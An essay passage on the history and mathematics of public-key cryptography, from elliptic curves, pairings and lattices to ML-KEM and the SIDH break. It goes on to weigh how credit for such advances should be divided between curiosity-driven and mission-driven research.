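The nineteenth multiple is the point at infinity, and then the cycle starts again. Multiples of a point can therefore replace powers in Diffie–Hellman. If Alice's secret number is 3, she sends (10, 6). If Bob's is 10, he sends (7, 11). Alice multiplies Bob's point by 3 and Bob multiplies hers by 10, so both reach the thirtieth multiple, which is the same as the eleventh, (13, 10). Repeated doubling makes multiples fast to compute even for enormous numbers. Eve has to work out which multiple of (5, 1) Alice sent, which is the discrete logarithm problem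 for curves.

### Why the keys are shorter

Index calculus, the fast attack on ordinary discrete logarithms, works because many numbers split into small primes. Nobody has found points on a typical curve that could play the part of small primes. Miller gave a reason in 1985, which a curve that Fermat studied, y² = x³ − 2, can illustrate. With ordinary fractions instead of remainders, the first four multiples of the point (3, 5) have these x-coordinates:

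- 3
- 129 / 100
- 164,323 / 29,241
- 2,340,922,881 / 58,675,600

When a rational point on an elliptic curve is multiplied by n, the number of digits in its coordinates grows roughly with the square of n. Very few points have short coordinates, so an attacker cannot collect enough of them to build the others.

That leaves attacks that would work on any similar system. Pollard devised the best of them, in which a program moves from point to point by a rule that looks random. When it lands on the same point twice, it can calculate the secret number from the two routes. On a curve with n points, this takes about √n moves.

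Hasse's bound gives the size of n. For a prime modulus p, the number of points differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. With modulus 17 it must lie between 10 and 26, and the curve above has 19. Helmut Hasse proved this in 1933 as an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. A 256-bit modulus therefore always gives about 2^256 points, and Pollard's attack needs about 2^128 hops. NIST treats the following sizes as equally secure against ordinary computers:

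| Steps to break | RSA or Diffie–Hellman modulus | Elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2^112 | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
| 2^128 | 3,072 bits | 256 bits |
| 2^192 | 7,680 bits | 384 bits |
| 2^256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits |

Doubling the exponent from 128 to 256 doubles the size of the curve but makes an RSA modulus five times as long.

If Valsorda is right about the NSA's advisory, the entry for 256-bit curves is out of date. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts this. The advisory accepts 384-bit curves and large RSA keys, but the NSA's earlier guidance already specified those sizes, so Hurst would expect them with or without a new attack.

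### Two inventors and a letter from Moscow

Elliptic curves entered cryptography as a way to factor integers. In 1984 Lenstra circulated a method that does arithmetic on a curve modulo n, the number to factor. Adding points requires division, which fails if the divisor shares a factor with n. The method is designed to produce such failures, because Euclid's algorithm then finds the shared factor.

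Neal Koblitz, a number theorist at the University of Washington, received a one-page sketch of the method. In *La relation agitée entre mathématiques et cryptographie*, Koblitz recalls that he then spent a semester in the Soviet Union, where nobody worked openly on cryptography. While there, he realized that one could also build a cryptosystem on a curve, and he wrote to Andrew Odlyzko at Bell Labs about the idea. A month later Odlyzko replied that it was good and that Victor Miller of IBM had just proposed the same thing.

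Miller, also a number theorist by training, started from a more practical problem. A Federal Reserve bank in California planned to protect transactions with discrete logarithms in a field of 2^127 elements, and Hewlett-Packard was starting to make chips for it. Miller's friend Don Coppersmith found an attack that took seconds. Miller, who had also seen Lenstra's paper and a new method for counting the points on a curve, began to look for a system that would resist attacks like Coppersmith's. He had been trying to persuade Odlyzko too, and says Koblitz's letter arrived on the day he succeeded.

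Neither Koblitz nor Miller expected to make money from elliptic curve cryptography. Koblitz says they saw it as a beautiful theoretical construction. He is surprised that Miller didn't apply for a patent, since Miller worked at IBM, which encouraged its staff to patent almost anything.

A company founded by three professors at the University of Waterloo, later called Certicom, sold elliptic-curve cryptography, and by the 1990s it was competing with the company that sold RSA. In 1997 the RSA company put sceptical comments about elliptic curves from eight cryptographers on its website. Rivest compared evaluating the security of a curve to evaluating "recently discovered Chaldean poetry". The company also argued that mathematicians had studied factoring intensively for hundreds of years. Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes (2008), in *Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, reply that most serious work on factoring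 began after 1977, because of RSA. They were not neutral in this dispute, but the record of factoring before RSA supports their claim.

The NSA helped settle the contest between RSA and elliptic curves. Koblitz and his co-authors describe a standards meeting in December 1995 at which RSA's representatives were casting doubt on elliptic curves. An NSA official left to make a phone call and returned to announce that the agency considered the curves secure enough for all US government communications. In 2003 the NSA paid Certicom $25 million to license 26 patents.

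### Counting points

The number of points on a secure curve must be prime or nearly prime. If it has only small prime factors, an attacker can find the discrete logarithm separately for each factor and combine the answers with the Chinese remainder theorem. Hasse's bound gives only a range for the number, and a curve with about 2^256 points has too many to count one by one.

René Schoof, a student in Amsterdam, found a fast way to count the points on an elliptic curve. According to Smart (2016), in *How Number Theory Enables a Secure Internet*, a visitor named Henri Cohen asked him whether such a method existed, and Schoof had the answer that evening. He thought it had no use outside pure mathematics, and a leading computer science conference rejected his paper in 1984. He added an application to finding square roots, which Smart calls relatively dull, and published the paper in 1985. Later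 improvements by Oliver Atkin and Noam Elkies use modular forms, highly symmetrical functions that are also central to the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

Smart concludes that even mathematicians cannot predict the impact of their work five or ten years ahead. Schoof did not foresee the use of his method in cryptography, but the method helped bring that use about. Miller saw Schoof's preprint in August 1983 and names it first among the things that led him to propose elliptic curves for cryptography. Smart's account instead makes it sound as if the method happened to be available when Koblitz and Miller needed it.

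Koblitz made a similar misjudgement. In a 1998 textbook he apologised for discussing the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the points on a curve whose coordinates are fractions, because he thought cryptographers were unlikely ever to use it. A few months later Joseph Silverman of Brown University sent him an outline of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that relied on the conjecture. The attack alarmed cryptographers, but after months of testing, Koblitz and several colleagues found that it was perhaps the slowest method anyone had devised for breaking such systems.

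### Pairings as an attack and then as a tool

In 1940, the year Hardy finished the *Apology*, André Weil published a way to combine two points on a curve to give a number in a finite field. He wrote the paper in a French military prison while awaiting trial for failing to report for duty. His method, now called the Weil pairing, turns multiples into exponents. If pairing P with Q gives g, then pairing aP with bQ gives g^(ab).

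Miller came to it through a challenge. When he spoke about curves at IBM in December 1984, the computer scientist Manuel Blum asked him to prove that breaking them was at least as hard as finding ordinary discrete logarithms. Miller saw that the pairing connects the two problems, but in the wrong direction. It converts a problem about a curve into one about ordinary numbers:

- Eve knows P and Alice's point, xP, and wants to find x.
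- She pairs each of them with a third point and gets g and g^x.
- She now has a discrete logarithm problem in a finite field, where index calculus works.

For most curves this does not help Eve, because the field is so large that she could not write down one of its members. Miller knew this, but he overlooked an exceptional class called supersingular curves. Early designers liked them because their points are easy to count. The curve y² = x³ − x, for example, has p + 1 points if p leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. On that curve the pairing turns a 256-bit problem into one in a field of only 512 bits, which is far too small to be safe. Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone published the attack in 1991, and for about a decade nearly everyone avoided these curves.

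The attack requires computing the pairing quickly, but the formula for the pairing contains polynomials of extremely high degree. In *Short Programs for Functions on Curves*, Miller (2024) recounts that he found a fast method in 1986, submitted it to another leading conference, and had it rejected. He thought it would interest very few people, so he just gave out copies. One went to Vanstone and another, in 1994, to Dan Boneh, then a graduate student.

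Boneh used it to answer an old question. In 1984 Shamir had asked whether a person's email address could serve as a public key, so that nobody would need a directory or a certificate. Boneh and Matt Franklin showed how in 2001. A central authority chooses a secret number, s, and publishes the points P and sP. A public rule turns Bob's address into a point, Q, and the authority gives him the point sQ as his secret key. If pairing Q with P gives g, Alice can then write to Bob without ever having contacted him:

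- She picks a random number, r, and sends rP along with the message.
- She pairs Q with sP, raises the result to the power r, and gets g^(rs), which she uses as the key to the message.
- Bob pairs his secret point, sQ, with rP and also gets g^(rs).

This is called identity-based encryption. Its drawback is that the authority can compute everyone's secret key, so users have to trust it as they would the central office that Diffie wanted to do without.

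Antoine Joux had used the pairing a year earlier to let three people agree on a key after each sends one message. These schemes need curves on which the pairing is easy to compute, so designers returned to the supersingular curves they had been avoiding, this time with larger fields. Some chose fields built up from the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and had to abandon them after Joux and his colleagues found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms in such fields in 2013.

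Miller's paper finally appeared in a journal in 2004, eighteen years after its rejection.

### Lattices from Minkowski to Regev

Shor's algorithm finds discrete logarithms on curves as easily as it factors, so the replacements that governments now recommend come from another part of mathematics. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In the plane, one can make it by taking two arrows and adding whole-number multiples of them. The arrows (13, 13) and (18, 19) produce a lattice, though it is hard to tell from them how close together its points are. Subtracting one arrow from the other helps:

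- (18, 19) − (13, 13) = (5, 6)
- (13, 13) − 2 × (5, 6) = (3, 1)
- (5, 6) − 2 × (3, 1) = (−1, 4)

The arrows (3, 1) and (−1, 4) produce the same grid, and (3, 1) is the shortest arrow between any two of its points. Lagrange and Gauss both knew this procedure, which resembles Euclid's algorithm. Nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest arrow in hundreds of dimensions.

Hermann Minkowski proved around 1890 that a fairly short arrow between grid points always exists, though his proof doesn't show how to find it. In the plane, if each cell of the grid has area A, every grid point has another within a distance of √(4A/π). The cells here have area 13, so the limit is about 4.07, and the arrow (3, 1) has length 3.16. Minkowski wanted to use geometry to answer questions about whole numbers, such as how small the value of a quadratic formula can be when its variables are whole numbers, and he called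 the subject the geometry of numbers.

In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published a fast method for finding a reasonably short nonzero vector in a lattice of any dimension, which they wanted for factoring polynomials. The method, called LLL after their initials, guarantees a vector at most about 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest, where n is the number of dimensions, and usually does much better. Codebreakers adopted it almost at once to attack knapsack cryptosystems, because finding which numbers in a set add up to a given total can be turned into finding a short vector in a lattice. For more than a decade, cryptographers used lattices mainly to break cryptosystems.

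The knapsack ciphers had failed because they used easy cases of a problem that is hard in the worst case. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai of IBM described a way to generate random lattice problems and proved that anyone who could solve them could also find fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. So if finding such vectors is hard for any lattices, the random problems are hard too. Nobody had such a proof for factoring. Ajtai's result is still conditional, since nobody has proved that the problem is hard for any lattice.

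Oded Regev, who later sped up Shor's algorithm, found a more convenient version in 2005. It is called learning with errors, and it consists of ordinary simultaneous equations with small mistakes in the answers. Suppose the modulus is 97 and Bob's secret is the pair 12 and 7. He picks random coefficients, works out the answers, and shifts each one slightly:

- 31 × 12 + 50 × 7 = 43, and he publishes 44.
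- 8 × 12 + 64 × 7 = 59, and he publishes 58.
- 77 × 12 + 20 × 7 = 94, and he publishes 95.

To send one binary digit, Alice adds up a random selection of these lines, working modulo 97. The first and third lines add up to coefficients of 108 = 11 and 70, and an answer of 139 = 42. She leaves the answer alone to send a 0, and adds 48, about half of 97, to send a 1. Suppose she sends 11, 70 and 90. Bob computes 11 × 12 + 70 × 7 = 40 and subtracts it from 90. The result, 50, is close to 48, so the digit was 1. If she had sent a 0, he would have got 2.

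Eve could solve for Bob's secret with school algebra if the equations contained no errors. Each step of the algebra multiplies the errors until they swamp the answer, so she has to find the lattice point nearest to a given position instead. Two unknowns are easy to guess, but real systems have hundreds. Regev proved that solving random equations of this kind would also solve hard lattice problems, although his proof requires the solver to have a quantum computer.

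### ML-KEM

In August 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys, as the federal standard FIPS 203. It uses learning with errors with modulus 3,329, but replaces each number with a polynomial of 256 coefficients. These polynomials behave like numbers in a system related to the ones Kummer studied for Fermat's last theorem. The extra structure makes the keys smaller. At the middle of ML-KEM's three security levels, the public key takes 1,184 bytes, while FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without the structure, needs at least 9,616. A public key for a common elliptic curve takes 32. The designers chose ML-KEM's sizes by estimating how much computation known attacks would need, because the proofs of Ajtai and Regev give bounds too loose to determine them.

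Web browsers have adopted ML-KEM quickly. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, reports that support for post-quantum encryption among the programs connecting to its network rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. The usual arrangement combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper has to break both. In early December 2026 eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible", in a statement that Tsai quotes.

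The structure that keeps the keys small may also help attackers. The quantum attack that Anthropic described on 30 November uses this structure and does not work on lattices without it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The attack gains most as the polynomials get longer, whereas ML-KEM reaches higher security by using more polynomials of the same length. But the group expects improvements to the attack, and asked NIST to standardise methods that rely on other kinds of mathematics. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the results, and that Anthropic's three other papers support the security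 of lattice cryptography.

### A theorem that broke SIDH

Relying on varied mathematics has its own risks, as cryptographers learned when they tried to make elliptic-curve cryptography safe from quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the scheme, SIDH, in 2011. It uses isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another that preserve addition. Alice and Bob start at the same curve. Each follows a secret chain of isogenies and publishes the final curve. Each then repeats their own chain from the other's curve, and both arrive at equivalent curves. To make this possible, they must also publish where their chains send certain points of the starting curve.

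SIKE, an encryption method built on SIDH, advanced to the fourth round of NIST's contest on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). Castryck and Decru posted an attack on SIDH on 30 July, according to Pope's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (2022). Castryck says in *Efficient key recovery attacks on SIDH* that the attack breaks all four proposed sizes of SIKE within hours on a single processor core.

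They used the extra points and a theorem that Ernst Kani, a mathematician at Queen's University in Canada, had published in 1997. Kani was studying how two elliptic curves can fit together into a two-dimensional surface. A chain of isogenies that starts from a pair of curves normally leads to a surface that does not split into two curves. The chance that it does split is about one in p, where p has hundreds of binary digits. Kani worked out exactly when the surface splits.

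The attacker guesses a small piece of Bob's route and uses his published points to build such a chain. If the guess is right, Kani's theorem guarantees that the last surface splits; otherwise, it almost certainly doesn't. She can therefore recover the route one piece at a time, as a burglar could open a lock that clicked after each correct digit. A 100-digit combination would then take at most 1,000 tries instead of up to 10^100.

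Other researchers found a similar attack independently. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* suggests that its faster methods might have constructive uses, and they soon did. Designers of SQIsign, a signature scheme based on isogenies, now use Kani's theorem to make the scheme faster. Like the Weil pairing, the theorem was used to attack cryptographic schemes before it was used to design them.

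### How long the mathematics waited

| Result | Use in cryptography | Lag | Who made the link | Their training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski's theorem, about 1890 | Random lattice problems, 1996 | About 105 years | Ajtai | Mathematics |
| Hasse's bound, 1933 | Elliptic-curve cryptography, 1985 | 52 years | Koblitz and Miller | Number theory |
| Weil pairing, 1940 | Attack on supersingular curves, 1991 | 51 years | Menezes, Okamoto and Vanstone | Mathematics and engineering |
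| Weil pairing, 1940 | Identity-based encryption, 2001 | 61 years | Boneh and Franklin | Computer science |
| LLL, 1982 | Breaking knapsacks, 1982 | Under a year | Adleman | Computer science and number theory |
| Schoof's point counting, 1983 preprint | Choosing secure curves, 1985 | 2 years | Koblitz and Miller | Number theory |
| Kani's theorem, 1997 | Breaking SIDH, 2022 | 25 years | Castryck and Decru | Mathematics |

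Most of these people were trained in pure mathematics, but all of them were already thinking about cryptography when they connected the two. Koblitz came closest to starting with a theorem and looking for an application, since he cared more about the beauty of the idea than about its use, but even he was asking what else elliptic curves could do for cryptography.

The longest lags are also weak evidence of how hard the links were to find. Hasse's bound could not have helped with public keys before anyone had proposed them, and elliptic-curve cryptography followed Diffie and Hellman's paper by only nine years. Boneh and Franklin answered Shamir's question after seventeen years, and SIDH, which Kani's theorem was used to break, appeared only in 2011.

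The organisers of the 2025 *Workshop on Elliptic Curve Cryptography* call the history of elliptic curves a textbook example of blue-skies research with unexpected practical results. That fairly describes the work of Hasse, Weil, Minkowski and Kani, but not that of Ajtai or Regev, who were looking for problems hard enough to build ciphers on.

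## How to divide the credit between curiosity and mission

Hasse and Weil worked out of curiosity, and Regev wanted a hard problem to build ciphers on. Sorting people by motive in this way doesn't settle how much of the benefit each motive earned, and that amount is what people usually want when they cite the case. "How much" can mean at least four things:

- Necessity: would the benefit have come without this ingredient?
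- Sufficiency: would this ingredient have produced the benefit without the others?
- Lag: how long did the ingredient wait for a use?
- Cost: how much did people spend on it?

Public-key cryptography had at least six ingredients, and only one of them is old mathematics.

| Ingredient | Date | Motive | Could something else have replaced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, from Euclid's algorithm to Euler's theorem | About 300 BC to 1763 | Mostly curiosity | For signatures, yes. For key agreement, only other structured mathematics, as far as anyone knows |
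| Posed problem | 1969 at GCHQ; 1974 to 1976 in the open | Mostly mission | The people, yes, since Ellis, Merkle and Diffie each got there separately. The question, no |
| Cheap computing | 1960s to 1980s | Mission and profit | No |
| Complexity theory | 1960s onwards | Mostly curiosity about what computers can do | For inventing the schemes, yes. For deciding what "secure" means, probably not |
| Measured hardness | 1970 onwards | A pastime until 1977, then mission | No, because users choose key sizes by it |
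| Standards | 1973 onwards | Mission | Any one standard, yes. Having a standard at all, no |

The order of the rows is misleading, because standards also came near the beginning. The US National Bureau of Standards asked for a public cipher in May 1973 and again in August 1974, as van Oorschot recounts, and Diffie heard about the plan that autumn from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. Every company that used a public cipher would need a way to deliver keys, so the standard helped create the problem that public keys solved. In 1978 Loren Kohnfelder, an undergraduate at MIT, added another piece by proposing certificates.

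Complexity theory's share of the credit is the hardest to judge. Cocks found his cipher without it, but Williamson's ignorance of it added to the doubts that made him hesitate over his own schemes.

### Doing without number theory

The usual way to test whether an ingredient was necessary is to imagine removing it and see what is left. Without the theorems of Fermat and Euler, there would be no RSA. Merkle's puzzles and Lamport's signatures would still work, because they can use any one-way function, and one-way functions seem to be plentiful. Barak (2017) writes in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* that "you can't throw a rock without hitting a one-way function", meaning that almost any long jumble of simple operations is hard to reverse unless it has a special property that an attacker can use.

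Digital signatures don't require number theory. The computer scientist John Rompel proved in 1990 that a signature scheme can be built from any one-way function. In August 2024 NIST published a standard for such a scheme, SLH-DSA, which uses no number theory, but even its shortest signatures take 7,856 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus.

Key agreement is different. In *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* (1990), Impagliazzo and Rudich asked whether Alice and Bob could agree on a secret key using only a one-way function. They considered "black-box" methods, which use the function's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. Merkle's puzzles are one such method.

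To find out what the function contributes, they imagined a world in which it is the only possible source of secrecy. Everyone there, including Eve, can use a box that scrambles numbers at random, so the only way to reverse it is to keep trying inputs. They also assumed that P = NP, so any answer that is quick to check is quick to find. This makes it easy to factor numbers and break any ordinary cipher, but the box remains hard to reverse because it follows no rule.

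In that world, the box can give Alice and Bob a shared secret only through questions that both of them have put to it. If only Alice has asked a question, the answer is no more use to the pair than a coin she tossed in private. Eve therefore tries to find the questions they have in common:

- After each message, she makes up a complete history for the person who sent it, including that person's random choices and the questions put to the box. The history has to fit everything that Eve has heard and everything that she knows about the box. Because P = NP, she can find one quickly.
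- She puts the questions from her made-up history to the real box and notes the answers.
- She does this many times for each message, so that each new history fits more of the facts.

If Alice is likely to have asked a question that Bob will also ask, it will eventually appear in one of Eve's made-up histories. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved that Eve almost always finds all the shared questions this way. The secret is then on a fairly short list, and she can usually pick it out with a little more work.

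A scheme that can be broken may still be useful if breaking it takes enough work. If Alice and Bob each ask n questions, the 1990 proof showed that Eve could break the scheme with about n^6. For n = 1,000 that is 10^18, which left open the possibility of a scheme much harder to break than Merkle's. In 2009 Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody cut the figure to about n², or a million. Eve already needs about that many questions to break Merkle's puzzles, so his undergraduate project was essentially the best possible scheme of its kind.

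A quadratic gap gives more protection now than it did in 1974. As Barak notes, the gap widens as computers get faster, because honest users can use a larger n. If Alice and Bob each evaluate the function a billion times, which might take a fast processor a minute, Eve needs 10^18 evaluations, or about 1,900 years on the same processor. But a company with 100,000 processors could do it in a week, and Alice would have to send Bob many gigabytes for every new key.

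Impagliazzo and Rudich were careful about the limits of their theorem. They showed that a security proof for any black-box scheme that builds key agreement from one-way functions would also prove that P and NP differ. They did not show that such key agreement is impossible. Proving that P and NP differ would not remove the obstacle, since Impagliazzo and Rudich also constructed a fixed imaginary world with one-way functions but no secure key agreement, and the usual kinds of proof would have to hold there too. A method that used the function's inner workings might still succeed. They knew of one general construction in cryptography that worked this way, a method of proving one's identity.

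### Which mathematics has worked

The random box fails because it has no structure, so key agreement seems to need a function that is hard to reverse but has some structure. Diffie–Hellman works because exponents can be applied in either order, a regularity that the random box lacks. The theorem doesn't show that the structure has to come from number theory.

Barak surveyed the structures people had tried for public-key cryptography and found only two well-studied families. The first contains RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, and the second contains knapsacks, McEliece's codes and lattices, where small deliberate errors hide the secret. Cryptographers can build from lattices almost everything they have built from the first family. Barak admits that the division is subjective, but it suggests that far fewer structures yield public-key schemes than one-way functions, or that people have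 found far fewer.

He and two colleagues, Benny Applebaum and Avi Wigderson, tried to find a third family in the mathematics of networks. In a simplified version, Bob publishes a large network that connects binary input digits to binary output digits. Each output depends on a few inputs by a fixed rule. The network looks random, but Bob has hidden in it a small group of outputs, say ten, that together depend on only nine inputs. Nine binary digits have 512 possible values, so those ten outputs can show at most 512 of the 1,024 possible patterns.

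To send a 1, Alice feeds random inputs through the network and sends all the outputs. To send a 0, she sends random digits. Bob then checks his ten positions, which Eve doesn't know. They always show a permitted pattern after a 1, but do so at most about half the time after a 0. If Alice sends each digit of her message twenty times, Bob will mistake a 0 for a 1 about once in a million times.

The hidden group must be small enough for Bob to list its patterns, which also makes it easier for Eve to find. The scheme is therefore safer than Merkle's puzzles but much less secure than people expect RSA to be. Barak is also unsure whether the scheme is really new, because ten outputs that depend on nine inputs resemble ten equations in nine unknowns, and looking for such a group resembles the problems behind codes and lattices.

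A more exotic route to public-key encryption starts from Diffie and Hellman's idea of a program too confusing to reverse. In 2013 researchers proposed a way to scramble programs that would provide such encryption when combined with any one-way function. Impagliazzo and Rudich's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method uses the program's code instead of treating the function as a black box. But Barak compared using a scrambler for this purpose to making a bottle opener out of diamonds, because the scramblers known when he wrote needed stronger assumptions than lattice schemes do.

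Barak offers a thought experiment that suggests how much the world would have lost without the two problems from number theory. In December 1977, a fictional mathematician named Dieter Chor finds a fast way to factor and to compute discrete logarithms. Experts conclude that public-key cryptography was always too good to be true, and for years they distrust every new proposal. The story isn't evidence, but it is plausible. McEliece's scheme appeared within months of RSA and remains unbroken, yet few people wanted its million-bit keys even without such a scandal to discourage them. Barak adds that keys of a million or a billion bits might have concentrated power, because ordinary users could practically exchange them only with a few large companies and governments, which would then carry everyone else's messages.

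The theorems behind RSA were not strictly necessary. Signatures could have been built from almost any one-way function. Encryption between strangers needed some kind of structured mathematics, and number theory provided the version with short keys, early enough for people to trust it by the time they wanted to shop online.

### Why percentages don't work

Neither the theorems nor the right question was enough to make public-key cryptography useful. The main theorems were in print by 1763, but for two centuries no one used them to build a public-key scheme. GCHQ had the question of how to build one for nearly four years before Cocks answered it. Even then, GCHQ got no practical benefit, because its computers were too slow and expensive.

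Ingredients that are useless without each other are called complements, and they make percentages of credit meaningless. Suppose that a secure payment system is worth 100 and needs just two things, a theorem and someone who asks the right question:

| | Someone asks the question | Nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is known | 100 | 0 |
| The theorem is unknown | 0 | 0 |

Removing either Fermat's theorem or Diffie and Hellman's question would eliminate all of RSA's value, so each seems to deserve 100% of the credit. These shares add up to 200%. If credit instead depends on what each would have achieved alone, both get none, and the shares add up to zero. A mathematician who says there would be no RSA without Fermat and an engineer who says the same of Diffie and Hellman are both right.

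A rule proposed by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953 makes the shares add up to 100%. One imagines the ingredients arriving in every possible order, gives the whole gain each time to the one that completes the set, and takes the average. If old mathematics is one of two ingredients, it arrives last in half of the orders and gets 50%. But the split depends on how the ingredients are counted. RSA needs both Fermat's theorem and Euclid's algorithm, and if these count as two ingredients, each of the three ingredients gets a third, which raises the share of old mathematics to 67%.

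Whether an ingredient can be replaced affects the shares just as much. Suppose the question is essential but either number theory or codes would supply the mathematics. Number theory now completes the set in only one of the six possible orders, when the question comes first and codes come last. It gets a sixth of the credit, codes get a sixth, and the question gets two thirds. Anyone who believes that McEliece's scheme could have done the job of RSA should therefore give number theory much less credit than someone who doesn't. Shapley's rule is consistent, but its results depend on the list of ingredients and on guesses about history that nobody can check.

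### Lag and cost

Lag depends on which two dates someone chooses, so it is less objective than it looks. RSA came 337 years after Fermat's letter to Frénicle and about one year after Diffie and Hellman published their question. Both figures describe the same event, but the first makes curiosity look very slow and the second makes mission look very fast.

Lag still matters to research funders, because most prefer benefits sooner. Economists express this preference with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a dollar that arrives after nine years is worth 77 cents today, and after twenty years 55 cents. After 337 years it is worth about one 21,000th of a dollar. At that rate, the future use of Fermat's theorem in commerce would have justified little spending by any treasury in 1640.

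No treasury had to fund Fermat's number theory. Runde (2003) points out in *Why I don't like "pure mathematics"* that Fermat was a lawyer and civil servant who did mathematics in his free time. Posing the question that public-key cryptography answers also took little time or money, only a term project, a small part of one of Hellman's grants and a night's thought by Ellis. Cocks found his answer in one evening.

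Computers cost far more than everything else in the table, but armies, banks and manufacturers paid for them for other reasons. If we divided credit by spending, nearly all of it would go to people who had never heard of public keys. That can't be right, which makes it hard to treat credit as a return on investment. The question and its answers were essential and scarce but cost almost nothing, and computers would have existed anyway.

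The low price of theorems like Fermat's also understates the cost of getting the next useful one. A funder would have to pay for the work of all the other mathematicians whose theorems nobody has used.

### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two US government agencies tried to settle the question by counting. The Pentagon began in 1965, after years of having to justify its research budget. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports that teams of military and civilian scientists studied 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope.

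Each team compared a weapon with its predecessor and listed the new science and technology in it. For each item, they interviewed the people responsible and traced the idea from source to source until they reached whoever first had it. They counted each step at which someone had a new idea and tested it as one "event". The teams spent about three months on each weapon and went back no further than the end of the Second World War. They documented 710 events, which they guessed was between a third and a half of what a fuller search would find.

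The results favoured mission. About 61% of the events were aimed at a particular weapon requirement, and more than 85% of the technological ones happened after somebody had defined the problem. Basic research directed at an assigned problem reached a weapon about nine years after the idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The best-known figures come from a 1967 article in *Science* by the project's leaders, which classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710 events, were undirected science.

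An early version had already caused a dispute in 1966. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded by commissioning its own study. A research institute in Chicago traced the history of five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in computer memories, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for studying unstable molecules. The resulting report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research.

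According to the magazine, about 70% of the events in TRACES were nonmission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Some went back to the 1850s. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its nonmission events had happened, but only 38% of its mission-oriented ones. Ten years before, the figures were 85% and 62%.

Both studies pleased the agencies that paid for them, but their designs are enough to explain their opposite answers without any dishonesty. Hindsight measured what recent research had added to existing knowledge, while TRACES looked for the origins of that knowledge. The Hindsight teams looked back about 20 years, which excluded the period when, by the TRACES figures, nonmission research was most active. They also counted only what was new compared with the previous weapon, so Newton's laws, which Minuteman I and Minuteman II both needed, never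 appeared on the list.

How much credit pure mathematics gets for RSA depends on how far back a study looks. All of RSA's mathematical ingredients except the Solovay–Strassen test date from before 1900. A Hindsight team investigating RSA in 1978 would have counted the test, Diffie and Hellman's paper and a good deal of computer engineering, and would have reported that pure mathematics had contributed almost nothing. A TRACES team would have drawn a long chart starting with Euclid, and both reports would have been accurate.

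Another weakness of both Hindsight and the NSF's study is that their percentages count every event equally, whether large or small. The magazine's article gives the example of the transistor, one of Hindsight's handful of basic-science events. Much of the other equipment depended on it, but it counts the same as a minor improvement to a component.

The Hindsight report is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It states that the project did not study the role of basic science comprehensively, and that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. The project also tried and failed to calculate a return on investment for each piece of research, partly because a better weapon came from a hundred or more small advances that were "synergistic rather than cumulative". This made it difficult to assign each advance its share of the value. It is the problem of complements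 again, with 710 ingredients instead of two.

The work at MIT and GCHQ fits well with Hindsight's best-supported finding, that most useful work began after someone had defined a problem. It also fits the TRACES finding that much of the necessary knowledge already existed by then. These findings are compatible, and the two studies conflict only in their percentages.

### The theorems that nobody used

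Both agencies started with successes and traced them back to the research behind them. This method can show what went into a success, but not how often research succeeds, because failures leave no product to trace. Public-key cryptography has the same weakness as evidence, because people tell its story for the good outcome and overlook theorems from 1763 that still have no use.

Most collections of such stories start from the successes. In *The unplanned impact of mathematics*, published in *Nature* in 2011, the mathematician Peter Rowlett and several colleagues described seven cases. Among them were quaternions, four-part numbers from the 1840s that programmers now use to rotate objects in video games, and the study of sphere packing, which helped engineers design modems. Rowlett concluded that nobody can predict which mathematics will become useful. All seven cases are real, but a list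 of successes doesn't show how much other mathematics has found no use. In medicine, *Fundamental science behind today's important medicines* (2018) likewise begins with the most transformative drugs and finds that they depended on discoveries made without regard to practical use.

Runde defends his own subject with four examples of useful pure mathematics, including a discovery about knots that helps biologists understand how DNA coils. But he concedes that most pure mathematics will probably never affect anyone outside the field. He argues that nobody can be sure in a particular case. That uncertainty alone doesn't justify paying for the research, just as it doesn't justify buying a lottery ticket.

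A fair test would follow all research forwards, whether or not it was ever used. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones came closest in *The dual frontier*, published in *Science* in 2017, which traced citation links between 32 million research articles and 4.8 million US patents. An article that a patent cites directly is one step away, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on. Of the articles cited at least once, 80% connected to a patent, typically in two to four steps. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

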